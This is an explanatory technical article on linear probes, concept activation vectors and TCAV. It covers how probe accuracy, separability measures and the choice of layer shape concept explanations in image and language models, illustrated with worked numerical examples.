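# Linear separability of concepts across neural network layers, and the choice of layer for concept explanations

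## Layers, concepts and concept directions

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights inside the layers until the outputs are right, but nobody decides what the numbers in between should represent. To find out what they do represent, researchers often fit a linear classifier, a very simple decision rule, to the numbers at one layer and check whether it can identify inputs with a property people have a name for, such as stripes, a wheel or an insult. In many trained networks, these classifiers do better at layers near the output than at layers near the input.

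One widely used family of explanation methods takes a direction from a concept's linear classifier and measures how the network's output responds when a layer's activations move in that direction. The user must choose the layer, and the same concept can look important at one layer and irrelevant at another.

### From the input to the readout

A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for one input. Choosing a layer $l$ divides the network into two parts. The first part, $f_l$, maps an input $x$ to the activation $f_l(x)$. The second part, $h_{l,k}$, maps the activation to a score for class $k$, called the logit, which can be any real number. A normalizing function, the softmax, usually converts the logits of all classes into probabilities. "Later" and "deeper" both mean closer to the output.

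The last step before the logits is nearly always an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

$$\text{logit}_k = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

Here $a$ is the incoming activation, $w_k$ the weights for class $k$, and $b_k$ the bias for that class. This map is the readout. The penultimate layer is the activation that enters the readout with no nonlinearity in between.

Which vector is the penultimate activation depends on the architecture. In ResNet-50, an image classifier that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, the last convolutional stage produces 2,048 feature maps, each a 7 × 7 grid of numbers laid out like the image. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, and a readout with 1,000 outputs converts the resulting 2,048 numbers into class scores. The penultimate activation is this pooled vector, and the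 full grid of 100,352 numbers comes one step earlier. *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed this kind of pooling, notes that it removes spatial information, so a stripe detector's pooled value no longer shows where in the image the stripes were. *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) describes pooling followed by an affine layer as the common design, and Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, list Inception and DenseNet as further examples. Some of these networks put dropout between the pooling and the readout, but it randomly zeroes activations only during training.

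The penultimate activation takes more care to identify in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a separate vector for each position through the network. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for the language model GPT-2. Each block adds to a position's vector the information that an attention step gathers from other positions and the output of a small feed-forward network. After the last block comes a final layer normalization, then a matrix (the "unembedding") that gives one logit for every token in the vocabulary. So the penultimate activation is the vector after the final normalization, not the one that leaves the last block, because layer normalization divides a vector by the standard deviation of its own entries, which isn't a linear operation.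 BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, also has a further projection, a nonlinearity and a normalization between its last block and its unembedding.

ResNets and transformers contain shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output. These networks can still be treated as chains if each link is a whole block.

### Linear separability and linear probes

If a layer produced just two numbers per input, each input could be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper, red for striped images and grey for the rest. The concept "striped" is linearly separable at that layer if a straight line can separate all the red dots from all the grey ones. If the red dots form a clump with grey dots in a ring around it, no straight line can separate them. A circle could, so the layer still holds the information, but not in a linearly separable form.

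Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the boundary between two groups of examples is a hyperplane rather than a line. Perfect separation is rare for natural concepts, so researchers treat separability as a matter of degree and measure it by a classifier's accuracy on examples held out from the fitting. Held-out examples are essential when there are far fewer examples than dimensions. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge dissertation, Martin (2019) used sets of 50 images per concept with Inception v3, an image classifier whose blocks produce between 81,920 and 352,800 numbers per image. With a hundred images in that many dimensions, some hyperplane will almost always separate any two groups, including two groups of random pictures, so perfect accuracy on the fitted examples is uninformative.

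A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, introduced linear probes to study the role of individual layers. According to *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting vulnerable code, language models are usually probed after every layer, with each probe predicting a simple known property of the input, such as the number of lines of code.

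### Building a concept activation vector

A probe needs labels, and most human concepts aren't among the labels a network was trained on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, got around this by letting the user define a concept through examples, such as pictures of striped things for "striped". The pictures can come from outside the network's training data, and a few can be enough. To test whether "arms" mattered to the class "dumbbell", they took 30 images per concept from a search engine. Unlike a class, which is one of the network's outputs, a concept in this sense is whatever the examples have in common, which may not be exactly what the user had in mind.

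The user then collects a second set of random images as a contrast. A few may contain stripes, which Martin does not consider a major problem. The user runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer $l$ and records the activations. At a convolutional layer, Kim and colleagues flatten the whole grid (width × height × channels) into one long vector. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) and others average over positions first, which gives a shorter vector but discards information about location.

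The next step is to fit a linear classifier that separates the concept activations from the random ones. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the set of points $a$ with $w \cdot a + b = 0$. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to this hyperplane and points toward the concept side. Scaling $w$ to length one gives the concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$. In the two-dimensional picture, the CAV is an arrow perpendicular to the ruler, pointing toward the red dots.

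To check that such directions are meaningful, Kim and colleagues built a CAV for the concept "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes that had not been used to fit it. The three closest matches were pinstripes. This suggests that the direction is meaningful, though people who already associate CEOs with suits will readily see that association in the result.

The original implementation fits a linear support vector machine, a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Logistic regression is the common alternative. Martin noticed a weakness in the first choice: since only the examples nearest the boundary fix its position, removing a single one can swing the arrow noticeably. He proposed skipping the classifier and subtracting the means:

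$$v = \mu_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{random}}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation of one set. This difference-of-means CAV still implies a classifier, the one that assigns each activation to the nearer of the two averages, with a boundary halfway between them. Every example has the same weight in it, and computing it takes no iterative fitting.

The difference-of-means direction has several names. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) derives a "pattern-CAV" by regressing the activations on the concept label and shows that, for a yes-or-no label, it reduces to the difference of means. The "SignalCAV" in E-TCAV has the same formula. *FastCAV* (2025) uses the vector from the mean of all examples to the mean of the concept examples. The overall mean lies on the straight line between the two group means, so this vector is shorter but points the same way.

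### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

A CAV describes where a concept lies in a layer. To connect it to the output, Kim and colleagues take one input, nudge its activation a tiny step along the CAV, and see how fast the logit of class $k$ changes. They define this rate as the conceptual sensitivity:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

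The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how strongly the logit responds to each number in the activation, and the dot product adds up those responses, weighted by the components of the CAV. Saliency maps, an older explanation method, use the gradient with respect to single pixels, while this derivative is taken along a direction that represents a whole concept. A positive value doesn't guarantee that the probability of the class increases, because the derivative only measures the change in that class's logit, and the same change in the activation may raise the logits of other classes by more.

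One sensitivity belongs to one input. For a statement about the class as a whole, the TCAV score (for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is the fraction of the class's inputs whose sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of class-}k\text{ inputs with positive sensitivity}}{\text{number of class-}k\text{ inputs}}$$

A score near 1 means that moving toward the concept raises the class logit for almost every input, and a score near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. A score near 0 normally means that moving toward the concept lowers the logit. But Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that the score ignores how large the sensitivities are and treats a sensitivity of exactly zero as negative, so a concept with no effect on the logit would also score 0.

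A small made-up case shows all of this at work. Let a layer produce two numbers, $a = (a_1, a_2)$. Two striped images have the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), with mean (4, 5). Two random images have (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1). The difference of means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the rest of the network computes the "zebra" logit as

$$h(a) = 2\max(0, a_2 - 1) - 3\max(0, a_1 - 2)$$

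Now take three zebra images.

The first image has activation (1, 3). Only the first term of $h$ is active there, so the gradient is (0, 2) and the sensitivity is 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. A step of 0.1 along the CAV confirms this, since it leads to (1.06, 3.08) and raises the logit from 4 to 4.16. The second image has activation (3, 2), where both terms are active. Its gradient is (−3, 2) and its sensitivity is −1.8 + 1.6 = −0.2. The third image has activation (1, 0), where neither term is active, so its gradient and sensitivity are zero. One of the three sensitivities is positive, so the TCAV score is 1/3.

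By the usual rule, a score of 1/3 suggests that stripes count slightly against "zebra". But the average sensitivity is positive, about 0.47, because the one positive value is eight times as large as the negative one. The score is also fragile, because the CAV depends on the choice of classifier and random images. A support vector machine fitted to the same four examples uses only the closest pair, (3, 5) and (2, 1), and its CAV points along (1, 4). Replacing the two random images with a pair whose mean is (2, 1) changes the difference of means to (2, 4).

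| How the CAV arises | CAV | First image | Second image | Third image | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, first random set | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.60 | −0.20 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Support vector machine, first random set | (0.24, 0.97) | 1.94 | 1.21 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Difference of means, second random set | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.79 | 0.45 | 0 | 2/3 |

The second image causes the problem. Its gradient is almost perpendicular to the first CAV, so a modest rotation of the CAV changes the sign of the image's directional derivative.

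### Testing against repeated random sets

Real networks behave in much the same way. Using one "striped" CAV at a late block of Inception v3, Martin found a positive sensitivity for 146 of 150 zebra photographs. But when he computed the score for the same concept, class and block a hundred times, combining ten sets of 50 random images with ten ways of splitting the examples, the mean was 0.48 and the standard deviation was 0.28, so a single run could have led to almost any conclusion.

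Kim and colleagues had anticipated the problem, since even randomly chosen images yield a CAV and a score. They refit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a fresh batch of random images, and run a two-sided t-test on the resulting scores. If they can't reject a mean of 0.5, they discard the concept for that class and layer. They also halve the significance threshold to correct for multiple testing. In their experiments, they used the test to discard a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet, an earlier Inception network.

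Later work uses far fewer runs. Aslam and colleagues fit 30 CAVs per concept and test at the 0.05 level. The melanoma audit uses only 20, but it draws new concept images as well as new random ones each time. Its baseline is also better, because it measures the scores of meaningless directions rather than assuming they average 0.5. These directions come from CAVs that separate one fixed random set from other random sets. A Welch t-test, which allows the two groups to have unequal variances, then compares their scores with the concept's.

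Passing the test shows that the average score is unlikely to be a fluke of the random images, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. The result also depends on how one builds the CAV. When Martin repeated his hundred zebra runs using the difference of means instead of a support vector machine, the spread shrank to 0.085 around a mean of 0.56, which is barely above neutral. A t-test that treated all hundred scores as independent would accept the concept on these figures and reject it on those from the support vector machine. The scores aren't really independent, because they share ten random sets.

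Using more random images per run doesn't necessarily make the TCAV score more stable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and the variance of each sensitivity shrinks with it. But the variance of the TCAV score often levels off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, like the second zebra above, because the sign of their sensitivity keeps changing between runs however precise the CAV becomes. They recommend averaging the score over several runs of moderate size. Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend using all the examples to train one good CAV and replacing the yes-or-no vote with a graded one, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about half a vote.

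### Readable and used

Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether the network encodes a concept at a given layer from whether the model's prediction depends on that concept, two questions that are easily confused. The held-out accuracy of the CAV's classifier measures the first, at least for encodings that a hyperplane can separate, and the sensitivities measure the second. Both results apply only to the layer where they are measured. For instance, Kim and colleagues found that accuracy for objects grows toward the output, while accuracy for colours is high throughout. The sensitivities take a special form at the penultimate layer, where the gradient is the same for every input.

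A concept can be easy to read from a layer without raising the logit for the class being explained. Martin built a CAV for "banded", a texture related to stripes, at the same late block of Inception v3. It sorted zebra photographs very well by how banded they looked, but its TCAV score for "zebra" was 0. He concluded that the concept was minimally predictive of the class. The score alone doesn't establish that, because a concept also scores 0 if it lowers the zebra logit for every image. Distinguishing the two cases would require the sizes of the sensitivities, which the score leaves out.

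If the classifier's held-out accuracy is no better than chance, the CAV is an arbitrary direction. The formula still returns a number between 0 and 1, because the gradient still has a dot product with the CAV, but that number doesn't measure the model's sensitivity to the concept. Chance-level accuracy also doesn't show that the model ignores the concept, since later layers are nonlinear and may well use information that no hyperplane at this layer can pick out.

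## How separability is measured across layers

Plotting probe accuracy against depth is one way to look for the layer where a concept becomes linearly separable. Accuracy also depends on the number of examples, the width of the layer and how the researcher fits the probe. Some of these change from layer to layer, so a rising curve may have little to do with what the network has learned.

### Why perfect accuracy can mean nothing

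Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out exactly when a linear classifier can fit any labels at all. Each of $n$ points can carry the label "concept" or "other", which gives $2^n$ possible labelings. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on as far as the dimension allows. Then the number of labelings that a hyperplane in $d$ dimensions can separate is

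$$C(n, d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

This version is for a probe with a bias term. Cover's basic formula is for hyperplanes through the origin, and a bias adds one to the dimension.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If a separable labeling of the existing points has a separating hyperplane that passes through the new point, shifting that hyperplane slightly can put the new point on either side, so the old labeling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing a hyperplane through the new point removes one degree of freedom, so $C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d-1)$, and applying this repeatedly gives the sum above.

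For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labelings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labelings give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. Once $d$ is at least $n - 1$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and comes to $2^{n-1}$, so all $2^n$ labelings are separable.

The *FastCAV* experiments used 60 concept images and 60 random ones. The last convolutional output of ResNet-50 has 100,352 dimensions, and 119 are enough for a hyperplane to separate 120 points in every possible way. A linear classifier can therefore reach 100% accuracy on the fitted images even with random labels, unless some images' activations are duplicates or exact linear combinations of others. The same is true after pooling, which leaves 2,048 dimensions. Cover put the capacity of a linear classifier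 at two points per adjustable weight, where exactly half of all labelings are separable. For the pooled vector, this capacity is 4,098 images, counting the bias as a weight.

Probes should therefore be tested on held-out images, but Cover's argument also shows that separating the fitted images does not determine how a probe will classify new ones. He calls a new point ambiguous if hyperplanes that separate the fitted points can put it on either side. With 120 images in 100,352 dimensions, every new image in general position is ambiguous, because a hyperplane can still separate all 121 points however they are labelled. Probes work on new images only because real examples of a concept tend to cluster, which Cover left out of his analysis, and because fitting algorithms choose sensible hyperplanes.

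Held-out accuracy passes a basic check with random labels. *To See or To Please* (2026) assigned random labels to 1,000 inputs and fitted a probe at every layer of three vision-language models. Average held-out accuracy was about 48% in each model, and no layer exceeded 53%. In the same models, probes that distinguished real images from noise peaked at 99% or more. Accuracy on a small held-out set is still noisy. An accuracy of 90% on 40 images has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between layers may be due to chance.

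### Width, scale and the choice of examples

Layers differ in width, and a probe needs more examples in a wider space. *RAPTOR* (2026), which introduces a method for fitting regularized linear probes, uses a simplified model to show that accuracy depends on the number of examples per dimension. It then varies the number of examples at fixed layers of real language models and finds that the prediction captures the main trend.

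In ResNet-50, the treatment of the spatial grid decides which layers this effect favors:

| Stage | Feature maps | Flattened length | Pooled length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 maps of 56 × 56 | 802,816 | 256 |
| 2 | 512 maps of 28 × 28 | 401,408 | 512 |
| 3 | 1,024 maps of 14 × 14 | 200,704 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 | 100,352 | 2,048 |

Flattened activations have one-eighth as many dimensions at the last stage as at the first, while pooled activations have eight times as many. The same 120 images therefore give the late layers more examples per dimension with flattening and fewer with pooling. Flattening also gives every grid position its own weights, so a probe trained on stripes only in the top left corner learns nothing about stripes in the bottom right. Pooling avoids this problem but discards location. If accuracy rises across layers with both methods, the change in the number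 of dimensions is much less likely to explain it.

Another remedy is to reduce every layer to the same number of dimensions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that projects activations onto 64 random dimensions before probing. Most language models have the same width at every layer, but their activations may occupy more of those dimensions in some layers than in others. For probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that the effective number of dimensions fell from 20–55 in early layers to 8–12 at the best layer. Lower effective dimension was associated with better probes, but it accounted for only 18% of the variance in their quality.

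Activation size matters because of regularization, the penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting noise. A probe on large activations needs only small weights, so the same penalty restricts it less. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found that activations grow eightfold in size from early to late layers of an OLMo language model. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) accounts for scale by standardizing each layer's activations with the training set's means and standard deviations. Standardizing can't change whether a concept is linearly separable, because a probe with a bias can undo it, but it does change which hyperplane a penalized fit selects. The same study tries several learning rates for each probe, selects one on validation data, and averages ten repetitions. Researchers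 should tune the penalty at each layer in the same way.

Accuracy can be misleading when the groups with and without the concept differ in size. If a tenth of the examples contain the concept, a classifier that labels every example negative is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, is 50% for that classifier. Schnoor and colleagues consider equal group sizes the natural choice for CAVs, since examples without the concept are usually easy to collect.

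The choice of those other examples can change the whole curve. Separating striped textures from random photographs may require only a texture detector, while separating them from dotted textures requires something closer to the concept of stripes. The effect was large in Reblitz-Richardson's language experiments. One set of sentence pairs differed in a single morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" against "greeted". Probes reached about 95% accuracy on these pairs, averaged over all 16 layers, within the first 4,000 training steps. In a harder set, the action stayed the same and milder words decided its moral status, as in lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Probes reached the study's threshold after 5,000 steps on the harder set, compared with 1,000 on the first. Even on the harder set, a classifier given only which words occurred got 63% right.

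The two groups may also differ in an unintended way. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examined probes for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, using questions from three datasets with different formats. A probe can score well on such data by distinguishing the datasets. The proposed test removes from the activations everything that a linear function of the format can predict, then refits the probe. If accuracy falls to chance, the original result came from the format. The social attribution study compares its probes with a classifier given only the scenario's text, and the probes did not outperform it in every model and layer.

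### Control tasks and untrained networks

Held-out accuracy can also mislead on language data, because the same words appear in the sentences used to fit the probe and in the held-out sentences. A probe can memorize that "the" is a determiner even if the network doesn't represent grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorization for part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag for that word in every sentence. To do well on this control task, a probe has to recognize the word and memorize its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

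They tested probes on ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers above its word vectors. At the first of these layers, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. So linear probes memorize a good deal, though far less than more flexible probes do.

Selectivity also reversed the order of the layers. The table shows the linear probe's results, including those for an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors:

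| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, where it hardly beats a probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read near the word vectors, which helps the probe on the first layer and on the untrained network. On the second layer, the probe reaches nearly the same accuracy with less of that help. The accuracy column therefore can't be read as a ranking of how well each layer represents grammar, though this doesn't prove that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

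Researchers disagree about the details of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the task unnatural, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but its control tag never changes, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task must come from the probe. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. An alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, since labels that are harder to extract require more bits. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), this avoids the tuning that selective probes need.

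The idea also works well for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state copied from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could make its predictions from a state's position alone. To test for this, one control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the second control, so they were detecting more than position.

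An untrained baseline measures how much of a probe's accuracy comes from training the network. The researcher keeps the architecture, replaces the weights with random ones, and fits the same probe at the same layers, so width, pooling and the number of examples are identical in both networks. Chance level is a poor substitute for this baseline. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT model with entirely random weights. Random word vectors still differ from word to word, so a probe can learn which of them accompany bad reviews.

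A linear probe sometimes does better on an untrained network than on a trained one. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports this for one type of linear probe on AlexNet, an image classifier, when 80% of the training labels were corrupted. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses finer baselines that keep one property of the trained weights and randomize the rest, which helps identify what in the training made the difference.

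### Other ways to measure separation

Accuracy can't rank layers that all score close to 100%. One alternative is the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Reblitz-Richardson uses a related measure, the smallest amount of random noise in the activations that pushes a probe's accuracy below 60%. Late layers tolerated about twice as much noise as early ones after correction for their much larger activations. Without that correction, the ratio was 7 to 15. The uncorrected measure works within one layer, and it can detect changes that accuracy misses. Fine-tuning on three different collections of text left peak accuracy at 74–75% each time, while average noise tolerance ranged from 5.63 to 7.38.

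The scatter ratio compares the spread within classes to the distance between them. With two classes of equal size, one can take the variance of the points around their own class mean, along the line that joins the two means, and divide it by the squared distance from either mean to the midpoint. With more classes, the formula is

$$R = \operatorname{tr}(S_W S_B^{+})$$

where $S_W$ is the average covariance within classes, $S_B$ the covariance of the class means, and $^+$ the pseudoinverse. Smaller values mean tighter, better separated classes, and in many trained classifiers the ratio falls quite regularly with depth. Multiplying all activations by the same number leaves it unchanged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, discuss a close relative from Fisher's discriminant analysis, which puts the between-class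 scatter on top and searches for the best direction. They object that it is expensive to compute and sensitive to outliers, because it relies on class means.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, propose a measure that must never lose an example of the target class. Among all half-spaces that contain the whole target class $A$, it looks for the one that admits the fewest points of the competing class $B$:

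$$s(A, B) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\min_{H \supseteq A}|B \cap H|$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation. The value is negative if even the best half-space contains more competing points than there are target points. The measure is called "directional" because swapping the classes can change the result. It is at most the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach on the same points, and equals it only when the classes are separable. An affine map that keeps distinct points distinct leaves the measure unchanged, so any change must come from another kind of operation. Wei and colleagues prove that a nonlinearity must improve it under certain conditions.

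These measures can give conflicting results for the same eight images. Suppose two layers each produce one number per image. At the earlier layer, the four images that show the concept have the values −6, 10, 10 and 10, and the four others have 1, 1, 3 and 3. At the later layer, the concept images have 4, 5, 7 and 8, and the others have 0, 0, 6 and 6.

At the earlier layer, a cutoff at 5 classifies every image correctly except the concept image at −6, so the best accuracy is 7/8. But any half-line that contains both −6 and 10 also contains all four non-concept images, so the directional measure is 1 − 4/4 = 0. At the later layer, no cutoff classifies more than six images correctly, but the half-line from 4 upward contains every concept image and only two non-concept images, both at 6, so the directional measure is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

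At the earlier layer, the class means are 6 and 2 and the within-class variances are 48 and 1, so the scatter ratio is 24.5/4 ≈ 6.1. At the later layer, the means are 6 and 3 and the variances are 2.5 and 9, so the ratio is 5.75/2.25 ≈ 2.6.

| Measure | Earlier layer | Later layer | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear accuracy | 0.875 | 0.75 | Earlier |
| Directional measure, concept as target | 0 | 0.5 | Later |
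| Directional measure, others as target | 0.75 | 0.5 | Earlier |
| Scatter ratio (lower is better) | 6.1 | 2.6 | Later |

The measures disagree because of the stray image, which lowers accuracy by only one image in eight but ruins the directional measure and inflates the variance. The right ranking depends on the use. If missing even one example of the concept is unacceptable, as in a filter for dangerous inputs, the later layer is better. If the concept set may contain a mislabeled image, accuracy is the safer guide.

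Cover's result also applies to the directional measure, because the same points are used to choose the half-space and to count the intruders. With 120 images in 100,352 dimensions, the measure would normally equal 1 at every layer. Wei and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer with the full training set of 100,000 images and still found many ties between layers. In each block from the third of the trained network's twelve onward, they certified perfect separation for 177 of the 200 classes. They found no separating half-space for the other 23, but their search isn't exhaustive, so one may exist.

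## How one layer can make a concept linearly separable

A typical layer applies an affine map, $z = Wa + b$, to the incoming activation $a$, then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of $z$. The simplest common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. GELU and SiLU are smooth functions with a similar shape. If no hyperplane separates a concept before a layer but one does afterwards, the nonlinearity made the concept separable, although the affine map determines where the nonlinearity acts.

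### What an affine map can and cannot change

Suppose a hyperplane separates the striped images from the others after the affine map, so that $v \cdot z + c$ is positive for striped images and negative for the rest. Substituting $z = Wa + b$ gives

$$v \cdot z + c = (W^\top v) \cdot a + (v \cdot b + c)$$

The right-hand side is an affine function of the original activation, so the images were already separable before the map. The same substitution works for a hyperplane that misclassifies a few images, so an affine map can't raise a linear classifier's best possible accuracy either.

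An affine map also cannot lower that accuracy if it is injective, meaning that it sends no two points of the activation space to the same place. In that case, for every $w$ there is a $v$ with $W^\top v = w$, so every hyperplane before the map has an exact counterpart after it. Wei and colleagues' directional measure has the same invariance, which they checked in their vision transformer, whose blocks contain an affine map from 384 to 1,536 numbers per token. They carried 72,000 fitted boundaries across these maps, and only 84 of 7.2 billion classifications of single images changed, because of rounding.

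A many-to-one linear map can destroy separability. For example, if two striped images have the activations (0, 1) and (2, 1), and two other images have (1, 0) and (3, 0), the second coordinate separates the two groups. A map that keeps only the first coordinate sends the striped images to 0 and 2 and the others to 1 and 3, which no single cutoff can separate. A later nonlinear layer could still separate them. But if the other images were at (0, 0) and (2, 0), the map would merge each of them with a striped image, and no later layer could tell them apart. Both examples contradict the claim by Zhang and colleagues that linear maps never change linear separability. Their theorem omits the condition that the map must be injective. Networks do contain many-to-one maps, such as the projection from 1,536 numbers back down to 384 after the nonlinearity in each block of the vision transformer.

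Some other measures do change under injective affine maps. Suppose two classes have means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and within each class the variance is 1 in the first coordinate and 100 in the second. The scatter ratio is about 25. Dividing the second coordinate by ten reduces it to about 1, although the classes are exactly as separable as before. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives a related effect for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearities. In these networks, a graded geometric property called abstraction increases with depth if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. So only a gain in exact separability, or in the best possible linear accuracy, proves that the nonlinearities are responsible, because other measures can improve smoothly across layers without them.

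### The XOR example

Suppose an input has two features, each either absent (0) or present (1), and the concept is "exactly one feature is present". This concept, called exclusive or (XOR), holds for (0, 1) and (1, 0) but not for (0, 0) or (1, 1).

No straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). If $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + c$ were positive for both points in the first pair, adding the two values would give $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. If it were negative for both points in the second pair, adding those values would give $w_1 + w_2 + 2c < 0$, which contradicts the first inequality. The two pairs also have the same midpoint, which would have to lie on both sides of any line that separated them.

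Two ReLU units are enough to solve the problem:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

| Input | Concept | Before ReLU | After ReLU | $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | no | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

A cutoff at ½ on the last column classifies all four inputs correctly. Before the ReLU, the three distinct points lie on a straight line with the concept's point in the middle, so the classes are still not linearly separable. The ReLU changes only one number, from −1 to 0, which moves one point off the line so that the three points form a triangle. A straight line can separate any corner of a triangle from the other two. The affine map does merge (0, 1) with (1, 0), but both have the same label, so this doesn't affect the classification.

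The second unit's bias matters because the ReLU only helps if it sets some of the unit's values to zero and leaves others positive. With a bias of +1 instead of −1, none of the values would be negative and the ReLU would change nothing. With a bias of −2, the unit would output zero for all four inputs and the points would again lie on a line.

Even after this layer, some methods of building a CAV miss the boundary. The activations with the concept have mean (1, 0) and the others have mean (1, 0.5), so the difference-of-means CAV is (0, −1). The resulting classifier uses only $h_2$ and misclassifies (0, 0).

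### When a nonlinearity is sure to help

Wei and colleagues give a condition under which ReLU, GELU or SiLU is guaranteed to improve the directional measure. They start from a half-space that is optimal for the measure before the nonlinearity is applied. This half-space contains every target point and some but not all competing points. Let $u$ be its outward normal.

Each of the three functions can change a number only within known limits. GELU, for instance, maps a positive number $t$ to a value between $t/2$ and $t$, and a negative number to a value between −0.17 and 0. Adding up these limits, weighted by the entries of $u$, gives a lower and an upper bound on each point's position along $u$ after the nonlinearity. The highest upper bound among the target points serves as a cutoff that no target point can exceed, so any competing point whose lower bound is above the cutoff is certain to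 be separated from them.

If every previously excluded point passes this test, the nonlinearity loses none of the old exclusions. Each admitted point that passes is a new exclusion. With $R$ as the set of these new exclusions, the measure for target class $A$ and competing class $B$ satisfies

$$s(\rho(A), \rho(B)) \ge s(A, B) + \frac{|R|}{|A|}$$

where $\rho$ is the nonlinearity.

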